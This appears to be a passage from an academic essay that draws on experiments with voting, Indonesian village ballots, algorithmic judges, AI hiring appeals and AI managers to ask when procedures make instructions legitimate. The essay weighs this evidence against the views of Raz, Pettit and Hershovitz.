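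The results give less support to the claim that a fair vote binds the people who lose it. Among players who had voted against the fine, 41 per cent cooperated in the first round if the vote had decided and 42 per cent if the computer had. They cooperated more under the vote in some later rounds, partly because they kept meeting supporters of the fine, who were more cooperative. Only 17 such players were in the groups that adopted the fine by vote, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on them.

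The study also compared a vote with a computer that chose at random. The players had no reason to think the computer's choice was based on what was good for them. They might have responded differently to a computer that imposed the fine because it had correctly predicted that they would earn more with the fine in place.

Voting does not seem to have this effect everywhere. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, in *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the original result with a new statistical method but found no effect in an experiment where people did real work and nobody's pay depended on anyone else's effort. Kamei (2023), in *Free riding democracy and sacrifice in the workplace*, also notes that voting alone may have little effect in tasks that resemble ordinary work. But Sausgruber, Sonntag and Tyran, in *Disincentives from Redistribution*, found that a tax on people's work discouraged them much less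 if they had voted for it. The tax paid for transfers within the group, so what each person received depended partly on how hard the others worked. Voting may therefore matter most where people need to rely on one another, as warehouse staff do when they share out the night shifts, and make little difference to an instruction that each of them can follow alone, such as which parcel to open.

### Ballots in Indonesian villages

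*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken 2010) reports a field experiment on voting in 49 Indonesian villages that were about to apply to a programme for money for roads, irrigation and other small works. Each village could propose one general project and one that only women chose. Olken randomly assigned 17 villages to choose by ballot. The other 32 kept the programme's usual meetings, where most of the audience were officials and representatives of village groups. About 48 people attended a typical meeting, in villages with an average population of 2,200. Where there was a ballot, about 800 people voted, or 79 per cent of those eligible.

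The ballots made no difference to the type of general project that villages chose, but people in villages with ballots were much happier with the outcome. Across both kinds of project, they were 21 percentage points more likely to say that the choice matched their wishes at least somewhat. They were also more likely to call the choice fair, and 84 per cent planned to contribute labour to the project, compared with 70 per cent in the other villages.

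Olken assigned the ballots at random, so the difference cannot be due to contented villages being more inclined to vote. The ballots might still have raised satisfaction by producing better projects, for instance by putting a road where more people could use it. Olken therefore controlled for the type of project, whether it was in the respondent's own hamlet, and whether it was the respondent's first choice. About 60 to 85 per cent of each main effect remained. Men and women were both more satisfied with the general project, on which both had voted, but only women were more satisfied with the women's project.

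Olken also considers whether local leaders had bought people's support. One village head persuaded a hamlet to vote for its neighbour's project by promising to lobby for the hamlet's own road later, and people in villages with ballots were 34 percentage points more likely to report that someone had lobbied them. But hardly anyone reported an offer of money or favours, so Olken thinks voting itself explains most of the increase.

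This is strong evidence, though it has limits. Olken recorded what people planned to contribute, not whether they did. The ballots' effect on perceived fairness was much larger in poor villages and disappeared in better-off ones. The ballots were compared with small meetings full of officials, so the results do not show that villagers would prefer a ballot to a council they had elected.

Hershovitz claimed that people judge governments partly by how they make laws, and the villagers seem to have judged their projects partly by how they were chosen. His opponents can accept this and still deny that the ballots gave anyone a duty to help build the road. An instrumentalist like Arneson can also count the villagers' extra satisfaction and promised labour among the ballots' good results.

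Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied people who do not get their way. An AI interviewer collected people's experiences of various policy issues, and an interactive display showed these alongside each policy's predicted support. In a randomised experiment, all 181 participants saw decisions that went against their own preferences, but those who had explored the display thought the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more. A display like this might help a defeated minority understand its neighbours, but it might also help a majority that wins every vote keep the minority quiet. The night workers who lost all ten votes to the day shift would have had a complaint even if a display had made them feel better about it.

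### Hearings, explanations and appeals

Research on automated decisions has mostly measured how people judge imaginary cases. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) told Americans about a man who lost a claim for a refund, was refused bail or got the longest possible prison sentence. The stories varied at random in whether the judge was a human or an algorithm, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could work out how the judge had weighed the facts. In two studies, with 1,710 and 5,086 participants, a hearing raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and so did reasoning that people could follow. An algorithmic judge lowered ratings by about 0.5 points in the first study and 0.6 in the second. An algorithm with both a hearing and understandable reasoning would thus score about as well as a human judge with neither, but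 below a human judge with both.

People also valued these procedures in later studies. Sun and Tian (2025), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, found that an explanation and a chance to appeal each made an AI loan system seem fairer, even to people it had turned down. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, explanations, hearings, notice and human involvement all made government algorithms more acceptable.

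None of these results shows why people want an appeal. They may want to correct mistakes, or to be able to answer back whether or not there is a mistake. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tried to find out by varying procedures and mistakes separately. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be assessed by. The table shows how each feature affected the chance that people chose a system.

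| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human decides with the AI's help, instead of the AI alone | 27.2 |
| A human will look again at a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human assessment from the start | 12.9 |
| The system explains its decisions | 12.8 |
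| Independent experts check the system for bias | 6.8 |

Wang and colleagues found that the value people placed on an appeal hardly changed with how often the system wrongly rejected qualified applicants, and they could rule out a change of more than about 3 percentage points. If people wanted appeals only to correct these mistakes, they should have valued them much more when mistakes were common. An appeal that reversed half of the wrongful rejections would help 5 in every 100 qualified applicants if the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of them, and 15 if it rejected 30 per cent.

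This fits Pettit's view that a right of appeal makes people less dependent on an employer's goodwill better than it fits the view that appeals are only quality control. But Wang and colleagues raise two other explanations. Applicants may have doubted that appeals would work at a firm that made so many mistakes, or may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. People comparing their eighth pair of systems may also have given some credit for every feature marked "Available", without working out what it would do. And the lowest error rate was 10 per cent, so there were always errors for an appeal to correct.

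Accuracy alone also doesn't easily explain applicants' preference for a human. Chen and colleagues found signs that people thought human judges fairer mainly because they believed them to be more accurate and thorough. If so, the preference should fade as algorithms prove accurate. But Wang and colleagues told people each system's error rate, and they still preferred a human decision by 24 to 29 points at every rate. Either they wanted a human for some other reason or they did not believe the figures.

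The study also found that about one applicant in thirteen doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that used it. An employer therefore cannot conclude from having plenty of applicants that they accept its software's right to judge them. Simmons similarly denied that people accept a state's authority merely by living there.

### Worse instructions that more people follow

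Having a say in a system can make people more willing to use it, even if its decisions don't improve. Wang and colleagues cite two studies by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. The 2015 study found that people abandon an algorithm once they see it make a mistake. The 2018 study found that they are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even when the permitted adjustment is too small to improve the forecasts noticeably. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Sele and Chugunova, in which letting a human intervene made people more willing to accept automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate.

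Suppose a program's instructions are right 90 times in 100, while workers using their own judgement are right 70 times. If the workers follow half of the instructions, regardless of whether they are right, and otherwise use their own judgement, they will be right 80 times. Now suppose a human reviewer lowers the program's accuracy to 86 but persuades the workers to follow 80 per cent of its instructions. The workers will then be right about 83 times, even though the instructions are less accurate.

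An employer would have good reason to keep the reviewer. By Raz's test, however, the program does better without one, because a worker who always followed it would be right 90 times instead of 86. Her colleagues' reluctance to accept the instructions does not excuse her from following them. The service conception therefore supports requiring a say when this improves the instructions, or when one person's success depends on whether others follow them. A say that only makes people more willing to obey may be good management, but it does not make the orders more legitimate by Raz's standard.

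Giving people a voice can also mislead them. Wang and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, which found that being heard makes a decision seem fairer to people even when they speak too late to change it. Some people may reasonably value the respect this shows them, but a company could exploit the same effect by holding hearings that it ignores. The Nation (2026) similarly argues that AI judges can at most make people feel that they have had justice, because machines compute and do not deliberate. This argument doesn't rule out every AI judge, since a hearing is worth something if what a person says can change the result. But it is a fair objection to anyone who offers high ratings as proof that a hearing was genuine.

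### Working for an AI manager

People seem to object more to the idea of an AI manager than to having one. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports a 2024 experiment on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Workers with an AI manager did not differ significantly from those with a human one in performance, motivation, perceived fairness of treatment or willingness to work there again. Yet in a survey for the same study, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI.

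The experiment suggests that opinion polls are a poor guide to how people will behave. In Pew Research Center polling that Wang and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions, but many of them would probably apply if they needed the job. Polls commissioned by software vendors call for even more caution, because a vendor can choose flattering questions and withhold unwelcome answers.

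But the MTurk result does not show that workers are content with AI managers. The study may have found no significant difference because it was too small to detect one. Online jobs are also short, and few people depend on any one of them for their rent. Someone who doesn't mind an AI manager for an afternoon may mind it a good deal after a year in which it has twice refused her holiday requests.

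*From Tool to Agent* (2026) draws on workers' accounts of AI systems that assign and coordinate their work. The workers described an assumption that the system was right, which made it easy to comply and hard to do anything else. They had been able to question human managers, negotiate exceptions with them and learn from them, but had fewer reasons and fewer chances to do so when an AI system took over part of the manager's job. Managers tended to think that a worker who departed from the plan was disrupting everyone else's work, while junior workers often felt that they were taking orders from a system they had hardly helped to shape. We can't tell from these accounts, or from the complaints of the staff at Andon Market, how common the problem is.

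The experiments suggest that high compliance can be a bad sign. If the system makes it hard to depart from instructions, a warehouse worker who is told to leave a leaking box sealed may obey and say nothing, and the firm will record this as a success. The service conception therefore gives the firm a reason to let workers object, even if they comply well without that chance.

### An experiment that would separate the two

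To find out whether people value an appeal for itself or for the mistakes it corrects, researchers need to give some people the correction without the appeal. A delivery company with 60 depots could do this by assigning them at random to three groups of 20. In the first group, couriers could appeal against penalties, and reviewers would correct the mistakes they found. In the second, couriers could not appeal, but reviewers would check penalties unprompted and correct just as many mistakes. In the third, nobody would review penalties until the trial ended, when the company would repay every courier it had wrongly penalised. The company would have to assign whole depots rather than individual couriers, because couriers talk to one another. It would also have to tell everyone how often their depot's penalties were wrong.

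The researchers could then measure how often couriers followed instructions that nobody would check, such as waiting ten minutes when a customer does not answer the door. Suppose 80 per cent waited in the depots with appeals and 70 per cent in those with no review. If 80 per cent also waited where reviewers corrected mistakes without being asked, greater accuracy would explain the whole difference, but if only 70 per cent did, the right to appeal would explain it.

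The company could also offer couriers €5 a week to give up their appeals. This would be most informative at a depot where the software had made no mistakes for months and the couriers knew it. Couriers who refused the money there would value their appeals for some reason other than better decisions, unless they expected the software to get worse.

If most of them refused the money, that would be good evidence that people value an appeal for its own sake. It would support one step in the arguments of Pettit and Hershovitz, who both rely partly on what people resent and care about. It would not prove that the couriers were right, because people can value procedures that nobody should defend. In many countries, for example, most men once thought it fair that only men could vote.

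Pettit also would not have to give up his view if most couriers took the money. They may sell their right to appeal for €5 a week because they need the money, or because they have always worked at someone else's mercy and no longer expect anything better.
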